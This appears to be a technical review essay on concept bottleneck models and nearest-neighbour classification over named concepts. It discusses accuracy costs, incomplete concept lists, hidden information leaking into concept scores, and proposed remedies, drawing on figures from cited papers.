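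However, a classifier that only counted words and word pairs was also nearly perfect, so the result does not show that the LLMs recognise the legal idea rather than just the usual wording. The team also looked for single internal features that detect each factor. In one of the LLMs, the best feature for "the information could be learned by reverse engineering" was also the best for "the defendant actually reverse-engineered it". CATO keeps these factors separate because they concern different questions. A similarity built on that feature would lose the distinction, whichever of the two names a person gave it.

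## How much accuracy does a readable similarity cost?

In *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2026), an ordinary neural network identified the correct species in 81.7% of the CUB bird photographs. A linear classifier that could use only predicted concepts got 68.6%. Both started from the same DINOv2 embeddings, so making the decision pass through 112 named concepts lowered accuracy by about 13 points.

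A nearest-neighbour classifier over concepts can lose accuracy for three reasons. Comparing distances may work less well than a trained linear layer, the list of concepts may omit something the label depends on, and the concept extractor makes mistakes. It helps to estimate these losses separately because they need different remedies. Better feature weights, for example, would not make up for a missing concept.

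### Deciding by distance

The distance itself seems to reduce accuracy very little. Zhang and colleagues' class prototypes came within half a point of logistic regression on CUB, and Saralajew and colleagues got a similar result without learning any prototypes. They rounded the concept scores of a trained concept embedding model (CEM), which also predicts a vector for each concept, to 0 or 1. They then gave each photograph the species whose by-class concept list differed from these hard scores on the fewest concepts. This was 70.5% accurate, compared with 69.5% for a linear classifier trained on hard scores from the same type of model. For a second model, limited to small patches of the image, the nearest list scored 45.1% and the linear classifier 47.6%.

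A more flexible classifier doesn't help much either. When De Santis and colleagues replaced the linear formula with a small neural network that used the same concept scores, accuracy on CUB rose only from 68.6% to 70.4%. Most of the 13 points must therefore be lost before the label-prediction step.

Other readable rules can be much less accurate than a distance. One model in the comparison, CMR, classifies with logical rules such as "crest and curved beak and no eye ring". It scored 0.5% on CUB, the same as guessing. De Santis and colleagues attribute this to the rules joining concepts with "and", so that one wrong concept breaks the whole rule. If a rule needed all 112 concepts and each score was right 95% of the time, independently of the others, the rule would hold for only 0.3% of the photographs it should cover. One wrong concept adds only 1 to a distance, and the right class usually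 stays nearest.

### What the list leaves out

Write Y for the label, X for the raw input and C for the true values of the listed concepts. The list is complete if, for someone who already knows C, the input adds nothing about the label:

$$I(Y;X\mid C)=H(Y\mid C)-H(Y\mid X,C)\approx 0$$

H is the uncertainty that remains about the label, in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. I, the conditional mutual information, is how much of that uncertainty the input would remove.

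The five yes/no questions gave a dog and a wolf the same answers. If dogs and wolves are equally common, someone who knows the answers still needs one more bit of information to determine the label. A clear photograph would provide that bit, so the list is incomplete by one bit for these animals.

No classifier that uses only the true concepts can make up for this. Its output is a function of C, so it must give the dog and the wolf the same label. The best it can do is to name the most common class for each list of answers, which limits its accuracy to

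$$A_{\max}=\sum_c P(C=c)\,\max_y P(Y=y\mid C=c)$$

The limit applies to a k-NN vote, a linear formula and a large neural network, and more training data doesn't raise it. Suppose a dataset has 200 equally common species, and 20 of them form ten pairs with identical lists. The missing information averages 0.1 bit per photograph, but even a perfect extractor would leave 5% of the photographs mislabelled.

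De Santis and colleagues tested incomplete concept lists on AwA2, an animal dataset with 50 species and 85 concepts. With all 85 concepts, the linear classifier reached 97.6% accuracy, the same as the black box. With only nine (black, gray, stripes, hairless, flippers, paws, plains, fierce and solitary), its accuracy fell to 74.2%, and a neural network that used the same nine concepts reached only 74.5%.

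When De Santis and colleagues allowed two linear formulas instead of one, accuracy with the nine concepts went back up to 97.3%. A separate network, the selector, chooses a formula for each image. For the dog and the wolf, one formula could label the shared answers "dog" and the other "wolf", and the selector would supply the missing bit by choosing between them. A person can read both formulas but not the reason for the choice, and the researchers acknowledge that the selector is a black box. A nearest-neighbour classifier would have the same weakness if an opaque network picked its feature weights for each query.

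In *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024) simulate an incomplete concept list by letting the input affect the label along a path that bypasses the concepts. Their method keeps the black-box network and edits its internal activations when a person supplies concept values. This avoids the loss of accuracy from an incomplete list, but the network does not classify by comparing concepts.

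Whether a list is complete also depends on who recorded the concepts and how. CUB's by-class labels give every species a unique list, so the list determines the species and I(Y; X | C) is zero by construction. With annotators' labels for each photograph, the best classifier Saralajew and colleagues trained reached only 37.5% accuracy, and they describe CUB as concept-incomplete.

Predicted concept scores can also give higher accuracy than the true concepts allow if they carry extra information. In one experiment in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), three true concepts predicted the label correctly 74.5% of the time, but a model's predictions of those concepts reached 95.9%. High accuracy therefore doesn't prove that a list of concepts is complete.

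### How concept errors reach the label

Suppose the prototypes of the true class and of a rival class differ on h concepts. They agree on all the others, so a mistake there changes both distances equally. Let W be the number of the h concepts on which the extractor's hard score is wrong. Each wrong score adds 1 to the distance from the true prototype, and each correct one adds 1 to the distance from the rival:

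$$d_{\text{true}}-d_{\text{rival}}=W-(h-W)=2W-h$$

The rival wins only if W is more than h/2, and the two tie if W is exactly h/2. If each score is wrong with probability e, independently of the others, then

$$P(\text{rival wins})=\sum_{w>h/2}\binom{h}{w}e^w(1-e)^{h-w}$$

For h = 4 and e = 0.05, the rival wins only if three or four scores are wrong, which has a probability of 4 × 0.05³ × 0.95 + 0.05⁴, or about 0.05%. A tie occurs if exactly two scores are wrong, which has a probability of about 1.4%. The table shows other values of h at the same error rate.

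| Concepts that differ (h) | Rival wins | Tie | Wrong label if a coin toss settles ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0 | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 9.5% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.73% | 0 | 0.73% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 1.4% | 0.73% |
| 6 | 0.01% | 0.2% | 0.12% |

If a coin toss settles ties, going from one differing concept to two, or from three to four, doesn't reduce the errors. Soft scores would usually do better than a coin toss, because a wrong score of 0.55 adds less to the distance than a wrong score of 0.95.

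CLPC mislabelled nearly a quarter of the CUB photographs even though its concept accuracy was about 95%, which on these figures should be good enough for a dataset whose classes differ on three or more concepts. Koh and colleagues' independently trained model had the same problem in 2020, getting 3.4% of concepts and 24% of species wrong.

One explanation is that some prototypes are very close together. The chance of mislabelling a photograph is at most the sum of the chances of mistaking it for each rival species. If each concept is wrong 5% of the time, independently, a 24% error rate would require the typical species to have at least five rivals that differ from it on only one or two concepts, or at least 34 that differ on three or four. CLPC's learned prototypes could be that close together. But the test with the nearest by-class list used a different list for every species and still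 got nearly 30% of photographs wrong.

Another possibility is that the extractor is worst on the concepts that matter most. Suppose it is wrong 30% of the time on the four concepts that separate two sparrow species, perhaps because they are small markings, and 4% of the time on the other 108. Its average error would still be about 5%, but the classifier would confuse the two species 22% of the time.

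The mistakes may also come in groups, judging by Saralajew and colleagues' figures. Their CEM had a concept accuracy of 94.9%, or about 5.7 wrong scores per photograph, but the average distance from a photograph's hard scores to the nearest species list was only 3.9. When the predicted label is right, the nearest list is the true one, so the whole gap of 1.8 must come from the 29.5% of photographs with wrong labels. For those photographs, the true list was on average about six concepts further away than the nearest list (1.8 divided by 0.295). This estimate is rough because the two averages may come from different training runs.

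If mistakes on individual concepts were independent, the correct species would mostly lose by only one or two concepts. A margin of six suggests that the scores matched another species' list quite closely. Labels assigned by class make this likely, because an extractor trained on them can learn to recognise the species from any clue and then output all of its listed concepts.

In the extreme case, every concept error would come from choosing the wrong species. The extractor would choose the right species for 76% of photographs and always output the complete concept list for the species it chose. If the wrong list differed from the right one on 24 of the 112 concepts, concept accuracy would be 95%. A distance can average out scattered concept errors, but it can't correct a complete list for the wrong species.

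### Accuracy in published comparisons

In Koh and colleagues' 2020 paper, the usual starting point, a standard network classified 82.5% of CUB images correctly. Bottleneck models, which predict the label from the concepts alone, reached 80.1% when trained jointly and about 76% when trained independently or sequentially. A network that predicted the concepts alongside the label, without basing the label on them, scored highest at 83.8%. Accuracy therefore fell only when the label had to depend on the concepts alone.

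Joint training lost only 2.4 points of accuracy, but it also leaves the most room for leakage. The other two models lost six or seven points, which is the fairer estimate from that paper for a readable distance.

The table gives percentage accuracies from De Santis and colleagues' 2026 comparison. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes, and its concepts did not come from human annotators.

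| Dataset | Black box | CEM | Linear formula on concepts | Neural network on concepts | Two linear formulas and a selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AwA2, all 85 concepts | 97.6 | 97.6 | 97.6 | 97.5 | 97.6 |
| AwA2, 9 concepts | 97.6 | 97.4 | 74.2 | 74.5 | 97.3 |
| CUB, all 112 concepts | 81.7 | 81.8 | 68.6 | 70.4 | 70.0 |
| CUB, a subset | 81.3 | 77.7 | 54.6 | 56.1 | 68.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.6 | 87.7 | 81.5 | 81.8 | 85.5 |

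The CEM column shows almost no loss of accuracy, but CEM's label predictor doesn't use the concept scores that a person sees. In Saralajew and colleagues' version, it uses an embedding of 16 numbers for each concept, and a distance between these embeddings would not be readable. De Santis and colleagues say that CEM and the black box "do not operate on concept predictions", and they leave both out when they compare how complex the models' formulas are.

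In tests by Saralajew and colleagues, CEM classified 76.9% of CUB photographs correctly, but a linear classifier trained only on its visible scores reached 69.7%. The same test on an ordinary jointly trained bottleneck model gave 69.0%. The visible scores are about as useful in either model, so CEM's advantage comes from the vectors behind them.

LICEM, a 2025 model from some of the same researchers as the mixture paper, is designed to combine the two. A network generates a new linear formula over the concepts for every image. LICEM scored 87.3% on CIFAR-10, nearly matching the black box, but 70.4% on CUB. A person can read the formula for one image, but nobody can check the formulas for all images in advance. Local feature weights can cause the same difficulty in a nearest-neighbour classifier, especially if a network generates them for each query.

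Accuracies from different papers are hard to compare. Koh and colleagues' sequential model scored 75.7% on CUB in their own tests, but *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) lists a sequential model at 69.9% on the official training/test split. It warns that an earlier random split, used by another method, can let test images influence the choice of model. The papers also use different image networks. A gap between a concept model and a black box is therefore informative only when the same team ran both under the same conditions.

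### Fewer concepts per decision

Few people would read all 112 terms of a formula or distance, so some researchers limit how many concepts can affect each decision. This limit changes how the models' accuracy compares with that of black boxes.

In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Das and colleagues (2023) generated the concepts with GPT-3 and used CLIP, a network trained on images paired with text, to train a new layer to score them. The final linear formula had only 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class. For comparison, they applied the same limit to the original network's unnamed features. The table gives the accuracies in per cent. Places365 is a set of scene images in 365 categories.

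| Dataset | Original network | Unnamed features, 25 to 35 weights per class | Named concepts, 25 to 35 weights per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.8 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.1 | 58.3 | 65.1 |
| CUB | 76.7 | 76.0 | 74.3 |
| Places365 | 48.6 | 38.5 | 43.7 |
| ImageNet | 76.1 | 74.4 | 72.0 |

The concept model is two to five points less accurate than the original network on every dataset. But on three of the five, it is more accurate than a network with the same limit on the number of weights, by more than six points on CIFAR-100. On those three, the limit lowered accuracy and the switch to named concepts recovered some of the loss. This may be because GPT-3 wrote the concepts for these particular classes, so each one tends to be more useful than a typical unnamed feature.

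The result holds only if the concept names can be trusted. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* points out that concepts learned this way are not guaranteed to match the ones human annotators would recognise.

The Matryoshka method itself uses human-defined concepts. It orders CUB's 112 concepts so that the early ones are highly informative about the species and overlap as little as possible, and it trains label predictors for different numbers of concepts. When the team trained the extractor first and the predictors afterwards, accuracy was 72.1% with 16 concepts and 73.8% with all 112. The result depends on how the model is trained, since another 16-concept version in the same paper scored 63.2%, below the 65.8% of an ordinary joint model with 16 concepts.

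If the extractor's mistakes were independent, the other 96 concepts should have helped more. Extra concepts increase h, and raising h from one or two to three or four cuts the error for each rival from 5% to 0.7%. The gain of 1.7 points fits better with errors that affect many concepts at once. Another possible explanation is that the extra concepts separate few species that the first 16 did not.

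A short list is attractive for a nearest-neighbour classifier because each neighbour's distance would have at most 16 terms instead of 112. But ties between hard scores would become more common, as with Derm7pt's seven concepts.

### Where the cost is close to zero

A readable similarity loses almost no accuracy when the concepts are easy to recognise and the list contains what the label depends on. On RIVAL10, the extractor gets about one score wrong in every 20 photographs. CLPC gets about 99% of the labels right, so a black box could beat it by at most about one point. On AwA2, using the full list of concepts did not reduce accuracy.

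The best example from medicine is Koh and colleagues' study of knee x-rays. Their bottleneck models predicted a four-level arthritis grade from ten concepts. The sequential and joint models had a root-mean-square error of 0.418 grades, slightly lower than the standard network's 0.441. The list of concepts is nearly complete because radiologists use these concepts directly when they assign the grade. The bottleneck models also needed far fewer training x-rays to match the standard network, probably because the concept labels gave them more information about each image.

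For recorded data such as a hospital table, the named features are the input itself, so C equals X, I(Y; X | C) is zero, and there is no extractor to make mistakes. The table may lack something important, but a black box trained on it would lack the same information. Only the distance can lose accuracy. In the tests of NN-kNN described earlier, a single set of weights came within a point of an ordinary neural network, or beat it, on every dataset except balance, where it was about five points behind. A readable distance can therefore reduce accuracy even on a table, and the remedy is a better distance.

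## What happens when concept scores carry hidden information?

Predicted concept scores sometimes predict the label better than the true concepts could, as in the synthetic experiment mentioned earlier. This is possible only if the scores contain information beyond the concepts they are named after, and this extra information is called leakage.

Leakage takes two forms. In task leakage, a score carries more information about the label than the true concept does:

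$$I(\hat C_i;Y)>I(C_i;Y)$$

C_i is the true value of concept i, Ĉ_i is its predicted score and Y is the label. The mutual information I measures, in bits, how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. Suppose two species are equally common and half the birds of each have a curved beak. Beak shape then doesn't help identify the species, so I(C_i; Y) is zero. Now suppose the extractor scores curved beaks at 0.9 in the first species and 0.8 in the second, and straight beaks at 0.2 and 0.1. Every score rounds to the correct answer, so concept accuracy is 100%. But each score occurs in only one species, so the score identifies the species and I(Ĉ_i; Y) is 1 bit.

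In inter-concept leakage, the score for one concept carries more information about another concept than the true values would:

$$I(\hat C_i;C_j)>I(C_i;C_j)$$

Some overlap between concepts is normal. If most birds with a crest also have a long tail, an accurate crest score will help predict the tail. Only predictive power beyond what this correlation explains counts as leakage.

### Telling odd from even with two useless concepts

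The best-known demonstration comes from *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. The task was to decide whether a handwritten digit is odd or even using only two concepts, "is it a four?" and "is it a five?". The researchers removed every four and five from the training and test images, so the true answer to both questions was always no. A classifier using the true answers could only guess, with 50% accuracy. A classifier using the predicted probabilities reached 69%.

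The researchers trained the extractor first, on the concepts alone, without the odd/even labels. Its scores still carried information about whether a digit was odd or even, because a predicted probability depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "four" and "not a four". All the images were on the "not a four" side, but at different distances from the boundary. The scores for "four" roughly followed the main direction in which the images varied (a correlation of −0.72), and that direction alone could tell odd from even 86% of the time.

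The concepts of four and five may have worked because they relate to odd and even, so the researchers also tried concepts with no meaning. For each concept, they split the space of possible images in two at random and labelled each image by which side it fell on. With 100 of these random concepts, a classifier that used the predicted probabilities told odd from even 92.39% of the time on a set of zeros, ones, sixes and sevens.

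In *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022) repeated the digit experiment without threes and fours and replaced the trained label predictor with a vote among the three nearest neighbours. They chose it because it needs no training, so any accuracy above chance had to come from the scores. This is one of the few tests of k-NN votes over predicted concept vectors, though it used only digits and artificial points on a plane. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

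| Data | Soft scores | Hard scores |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, odd or even, no threes or fours | 67.3 | 50.5 |
| Points for which the concept is never true | 98.1 | 47.4 |
| Points for which the concept is unrelated to the label | 85.6 | 49.5 |

Neighbour voting is clearly open to leakage and may be unusually sensitive to it, because a nearest-neighbour search uses only the order of the distances. If every image scores below 0.005 on "is it a four?", an explanation printed to two decimal places would show 0.00 for all of them, but the search would still rank them by the digits the printout left off.

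### What leakage does to a distance

In the digit experiment, nobody would have trusted the explanation, since the two concepts were obviously useless. Leakage is harder to notice when the concepts are sensible. For example, a query bird and two stored birds might each be scored on two concepts.

| | Curved beak | Dark wing | Rounded | Soft distance to query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 0.95 | 0.60 | (1, 1) | |
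| A | 0.95 | 0.62 | (1, 1) | 0 + 0.02 = 0.02 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.95 | (1, 1) | 0.25 + 0.35 = 0.60 |

With hard scores, all three birds have a curved beak and a dark wing, so A and B are both at distance 0 from the query. With soft scores, A is much nearer. The explanation would be that A matches the query almost perfectly on both concepts, while B differs on both.

The difference in the wing score could be real, if the query and A both have medium-brown wings and B's are black. It could reflect uncertainty, if the wing is partly hidden in the photographs of the query and A. Or it could come from something unrelated to wings, such as a habitat that the query and A share. The number 0.35 is the same in all three cases, and neither concept name would help a reader tell them apart.

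*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, but spread is not one of the concepts, so training can push the model to encode signs of it in the tumour grade score. In a nearest-neighbour system, a doctor would then see a patient matched with earlier patients "because of tumour grade" when the match was based on spread. The neighbours might even be better chosen, but the doctor would trust them for the wrong reason.

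Small leaks can also add up. If each of 112 bird scores were 0.02 higher in photographs taken in bright light, two photographs of the same bird in different light would be 2.24 apart. That is more than if they disagreed completely on two concepts, yet no single term would look suspicious.

Learned feature weights can make the explanation worse. In the example of two species with the same mix of beaks, a method that sets weights to improve prediction would give "curved beak" a large weight, because the decimals of its score identify the species. A reader would wrongly conclude that beak shape separates the two species. *Promises and Pitfalls* reports a similar effect in an artificial dataset, where one concept appeared more important in the trained label predictor than it was in the rule that generated the labels.

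### How researchers measure leakage

Concept accuracy is a poor guide to whether concept scores carry hidden information. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on synthetic pictures of simple shapes, and both predicted the concepts perfectly. They then replaced every score with its true value, which changed only the decimals. One model did as well as a label predictor trained on the true concepts. The other fell 67 percentage points short, so it had been relying almost entirely on the decimals.

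Their own measures follow the two definitions closely. The concepts-task leakage score for concept i is

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i=\max\Big(0,\ \frac{I(\hat C_i;Y)-I(C_i;Y)}{H(Y)}\Big)$$

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label. If the label is worth 1 bit, the true concept provides 0.2 bits and the score provides 0.5, the leakage score is 0.3. The interconcept score works in the same way, except that it compares predicted concepts with each other rather than with the true values. Both scores were close to zero for hard models, as they should be. An older measure, which trains a small network for every pair of concepts, was well above zero even for those.

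Parisini and colleagues compared their leakage scores with the accuracy lost after replacing all the concepts, as in the example above. On the CUB birds, the correlation was 0.72 for concepts-task leakage and 0.67 for interconcept leakage. On a set of skin images, the correlations were only 0.49 and 0.41. They also found that leakage fell as training put more emphasis on concept accuracy, but it never reached zero in models with soft scores.

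CTL looks at one concept at a time, so it can miss information that appears only when someone combines several scores. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, measure the whole list of scores at once:

$$I(Y;\hat C\mid C)=H(Y\mid C)-H(Y\mid \hat C,C)$$

To estimate the leakage, the researchers trained one classifier to predict the label from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true concepts and the scores. Each classifier's average error, measured in bits, estimates how much uncertainty about the label remains. If the first leaves 1.2 bits and the second leaves 0.9, the estimated leakage is 0.3 bits. The researchers tested this mainly on artificial data in which they could control the amount of hidden information, and the estimate fell as they reduced it. The estimates depended on the type of classifier, and some were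 negative, which is impossible for a true amount of information.

This measure fails on CUB with by-class concept labels because those labels completely determine the species. H(Y | C) is then zero, so the measured leakage is also zero, whatever the scores contain.

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* shows where the hidden information enters. The method first builds a decision tree on the true yes/no concepts. When the tree cannot separate a group of images any further, the method splits the group by the soft scores of the concepts the tree has already used. Any improvement must come from information in the scores beyond yes or no. For example, a group with 20 photographs of each of two species has 1 bit of uncertainty about the species. If a soft split puts 18 photographs of the first species and 2 of the second in one group, and the reverse in the other,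 0.47 bits remain, so the leakage is 0.53 bits.

In one example from the paper, the concepts could not separate red-bellied from red-headed woodpeckers. The soft split separated them by testing whether the probability of a solid breast pattern was above 70%. A reader can at least see this rule and judge it. The rule may even be legitimate, because the extractor could have detected a real difference in the breast that the yes/no label was too coarse to record.

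### Testing neighbours directly

All three measures come from work on models with a trained label predictor, and their results do not directly show how hidden information affects a distance. Mutual information does not depend on the size of a difference between scores. If the beak scores for the two species were 0.900 and 0.899 instead of 0.9 and 0.8, they would identify the species just as well, but the beak's contribution to the distance would drop from 0.1 to 0.001. A difference that small could decide the nearest neighbour when two cases tie on everything else, but would otherwise hardly matter.

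A more direct test would find the k nearest stored cases for each test photograph, first with soft scores and then with hard scores, including every case tied for last place. The overlap between the two sets and the share of predicted labels that change would show how much the neighbours and labels depend on the decimals in the soft scores.

Accuracy among the tied cases would be especially informative. Suppose 40 stored photographs match a query on every hard (yes/no) score, and half of them show the right species. Picking one at random would be right 50% of the time. If the soft distance picks the right species for 80% of such queries, the extra 30 points come from information that the yes/no scores leave out.

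This information could be a real difference in shade or a reasonable doubt about a hidden wing, rather than leakage. To check, researchers could show people the query with A and B, without the scores, and ask whose wing is more like the query's. If people choose B or cannot choose, "dark wing" is a poor explanation for preferring A. Lockhart and colleagues' comparison did not need this step because their concepts were useless by design.

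### What the remedies cost

Some obvious remedies do not work. Training the extractor before the label predictor did not prevent the leak in the digit experiment. *Promises and Pitfalls* also tested adding a spare, unnamed score to absorb information the named concepts lacked. The label in this test depended on whether at least two of three numbers were positive, and the model had concept labels for only two of the numbers. The spare score did not reliably capture the third number, and the named scores still carried information about it.

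Rounding the scores is the simplest remedy that works, at least in part. It lowered accuracy by about nine points in the tree-based paper's test on CUB with 45 of the 112 concepts. A decision tree's accuracy fell from 55.59% with soft scores to 46.51% with hard ones, and a more flexible label predictor's fell from 65.23% to 56.07%.

Rounding also removes genuine uncertainty. Lockhart and colleagues built a dataset in which one class consisted entirely of cases where the concept was ambiguous, so uncertainty about the concept was good evidence for that class. The three-neighbour vote was 99.7% accurate with soft scores and 51.9% with hard ones. They recovered most of the loss with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the extractor many times with random parts of the network switched off. They rounded the result of each run and averaged them, so a score of 0.7 meant that 70% of the runs rounded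 to yes. Accuracy rose to 95.2%, while on the digits without threes and fours it stayed at chance (50.2%). Averaging the results without rounding them first brought the leakage back.

Hard scores can still carry hidden information about a case if there are enough of them. In the experiment with random concepts, 100 meaningless yes/no answers were enough to tell odd from even 78.27% of the time. These were the true answers, so the result does not count as leakage under the definitions above. But two images that match on nearly all of 100 arbitrary concepts are probably similar in ways that none of those concepts describes. The same may be true of two texts that agree on thousands of generated questions.

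Independent training fits the label predictor to annotators' concept labels only, so it never learns from the decimals in predicted scores. In a nearest-neighbour system, the equivalent is storing the annotators' concept vectors. If they marked both A and B as (1, 1), the query is at distance 0.05 + 0.40 = 0.45 from each, and hidden information can no longer separate them. It can still affect the choice between stored cases with different concept vectors, because the query's scores remain soft. This remedy needs annotations for every stored case, and it can reduce accuracy as much as rounding does. In the tree-based paper, the more flexible label predictor scored 53.74% on CUB with independent training, compared with 65.23% when it learned from predicted scores.

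Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, try to keep hidden information out of the scores during training. They point out that training an ordinary concept bottleneck model (CBM) rewards a score for predicting its concept but doesn't penalise it for carrying anything else. Their minimal CBM adds a penalty for any part of a score that the concept's true value can't predict. For a yes/no concept, the target is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, and the penalty grows with the squared gap between the score and the target. For an image with a curved beak, a score of 2 gives a squared gap of 1, while a score of 2.8 gives 0.04. The penalty therefore pushes all images with curved beaks towards the same score for that concept, whatever else they show.

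To check the result, the team chose properties that were missing from the concept list but related to the label. They estimated what share of the uncertainty about these properties the scores removed beyond what the true concepts removed. The table shows this hidden information and the label accuracy, both in per cent. MPI3D and Shapes3D are image datasets of simple objects.

| Dataset | Hidden information, ordinary CBM | Hidden information, strictest penalty | Accuracy, ordinary CBM | Accuracy, mild penalty | Accuracy, strictest penalty |
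|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 92.7 | 24.9 |
| Shapes3D | 18.1 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 30.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5 | 17.6 | 73.8 | 72.4 | 70.5 |
| CUB | 3.8 | 2.4 | 77.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| AwA2 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 91.1 | 90.6 | 88.7 |

Accuracy collapsed on MPI3D because the label there is the object's shape, which the listed concepts do little to predict. About 75 points of the ordinary model's 99.9% accuracy had depended on hidden information. On photographs, the penalty lowered accuracy by only two to four points, but it also removed less of the hidden information. On CIFAR-10 it left almost all of it in place, and the team acknowledges that complete removal is difficult on such varied images.

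Concept scores can distort distances by carrying information unrelated to the label. On Shapes3D, knowing an ordinary CBM's scores removed 20.6% of the uncertainty about the scene's orientation. A trained label predictor can learn to ignore this information, but an unweighted distance counts every difference, so two identical objects seen from different angles would be further apart. Even the mildest penalty reduced this information to zero without lowering accuracy on Shapes3D. However, Almudévar and colleagues did not test a nearest-neighbour vote. Their training adds random noise to the scores, which hides small differences, so a neighbour search over the scores without the noise could still pick up any that remain.

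### The case for keeping some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that eliminating leakage is the wrong goal. Concept lists are usually incomplete, because annotation is expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a task will need. If the label depends on something outside the list, a model without leakage can't be accurate. People tend to value accuracy highly, so they probably won't use a readable model that performs much worse.

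He therefore distinguishes a harmless kind, which he calls benign leakage. It requires each concept's representation to have two parts, a concept part that a person can correct and a residual part for everything else. Write C̄_i for the concept part and R_i for the residual, and let R stand for all the residuals together. The first condition is sufficiency:

$$I(Y;R\mid C)\approx I(Y;X\mid C)$$

The residuals must supply whatever the input X says about the label beyond the true concepts. For the dog and the wolf with identical answers to five questions, that is the one missing bit. The other condition is localisation:

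$$I(Y;\bar C_i\mid R_i,\hat C_{-i})\approx I(Y;C_i\mid C_{-i})$$

The subscript −i means all concepts except i. The concept part must be as informative about the label as the true concept is, once the rest is known. If the residual also recorded whether the animal is furry, the concept part for "furry" would add no information, and correcting it might have no effect.

To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss that measures the error on the label when all the concept parts are replaced with their true values and the residuals are left unchanged. He proves that, under idealised assumptions, minimising this error makes the residuals as informative as possible about what the concepts lack. He has no such proof for localisation, but he hypothesises that training tends to find simple solutions, and that reading a concept from the place where the corrections appear is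 simpler than encoding it again somewhere else.

His main experiment used CUB with only 22 of the 112 concepts. It compared an independently trained model, which had as little leakage as possible, with a hybrid that had 500 unnamed numbers beside the 22 concepts and used the new loss term. The hybrid classified 73.31% of photographs correctly and the independent model 47.61%. They predicted the concepts about equally well, with average AUCs of 93.65% and 93.90%.

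Espinosa Zarlenga then asked whether the hybrid and independent models used the concepts in the same way. For each species, he listed the five inputs with the largest weights in each model's linear label predictor. The two models shared an average of 4.31 of the five, although the hybrid had 522 inputs. Two independent models that differed only in their random starting points shared 4.45, while a hybrid without the new loss term shared only 2.01 with the independent model. He concludes that if the independent model counts as interpretable, it is unclear why the hybrid should not.

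He also argues that a partial explanation is still useful. When the list of concepts is incomplete, a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either, and it makes many more mistakes. He accepts that leakage may help a model exploit misleading patterns and may do harm when conditions change after training, but he treats these as general problems of neural networks and does not address them.

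The accuracy result is strong, and he reports the same trends on several other datasets, but the evidence about interpretability is weaker. The five largest weights may belong to named concepts while the other inputs decide most cases. If every input lies between 0 and 1, five weights of 2 can contribute at most 10 to a species' total, but 500 weights of 0.1 can contribute up to 50. The hybrid's lead of nearly 26 points came from information outside the 22 true concepts, so the named concepts alone can't explain why the label was right for at least a quarter of the photographs. Similar AUCs aren't enough to establish interpretability either, because Parisini and colleagues' two models both had perfect concept scores but very different amounts of leakage.

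### Would the defence work for a distance?

A trained label predictor learns how much to rely on the 500 unnamed numbers, but a plain distance gives every coordinate equal weight. If the numbers run from 0 to 1 and two photographs differ by 0.05 on each, the unnamed part of the distance is 25. The named part would be only 22 even if the photographs disagreed on all 22 named concepts, so the distance would mostly reflect the unnamed numbers.

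The unnamed coordinates could share a single weight, which the designer would fit by checking how well the nearest neighbours predict the label. The explanation could then include their share of the distance. If the named terms add up to 0.6 and the weighted unnamed terms to 0.4, a reader would know that at least 40% of the distance is unexplained. There is no equally simple figure for a linear label predictor, because its positive and negative terms can cancel.

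The program could also use the unnamed coordinates only to break ties. It would first find the stored cases that best match the query on hard concept scores, then rank those cases by the embedding. The named concepts would always take priority, even when the extractor had made a mistake, so this design would depend heavily on the quality of the hard scores.

Espinosa Zarlenga's experiments all use trained label predictors, so we don't know how much of the 26 points either design would recover. With soft scores, the first design's named terms could still carry hidden information, since the spare score in the earlier test did not stop the named scores from leaking. If the wolf's missing bit leaked into the score for "furry", the explanation would attribute the match to fur. Ranking by hard scores first would guard against this. As long as the hard scores were right, a reader would see that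 the stored dogs and wolves all match the query on the five questions, and that the unnamed coordinates alone had put the wolves first.

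## Does the opacity move into the concept extractor?

A distance over predicted concepts is only as good as the concept scores, which come from a neural network. Suppose a program matches a query bird with a stored one because both score about 0.9 on "curved beak" and 0.8 on "dark wing". A birdwatcher can check the distance, which is a sum of small differences. But if she asks why the beak scored 0.9, the only answer is that a network with millions of weights produced that number. Concepts let her see why two photographs are near each other, which an embedding wouldn't, but they don't let her see why the photographs got those scores. Huang, Song and colleagues (2024) write in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models* that, in concept models generally, the step from concepts to label is transparent but the step from image to concepts "remains a black box".

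The usual reply is that a name makes the network's output checkable. A person can look at a photograph and judge whether 0.9 is a reasonable score for "curved beak", but can't judge whether 0.9 is the right value for coordinate 317 of an embedding, because that coordinate has no stated meaning. A team can also measure the extractor's accuracy on each concept, then retrain it on the concepts it gets wrong or drop them. Two hundred labelled photographs would be enough to estimate an accuracy of 90% to within about four percentage points, although a concept that only 5% of birds have would appear in only about ten of them.

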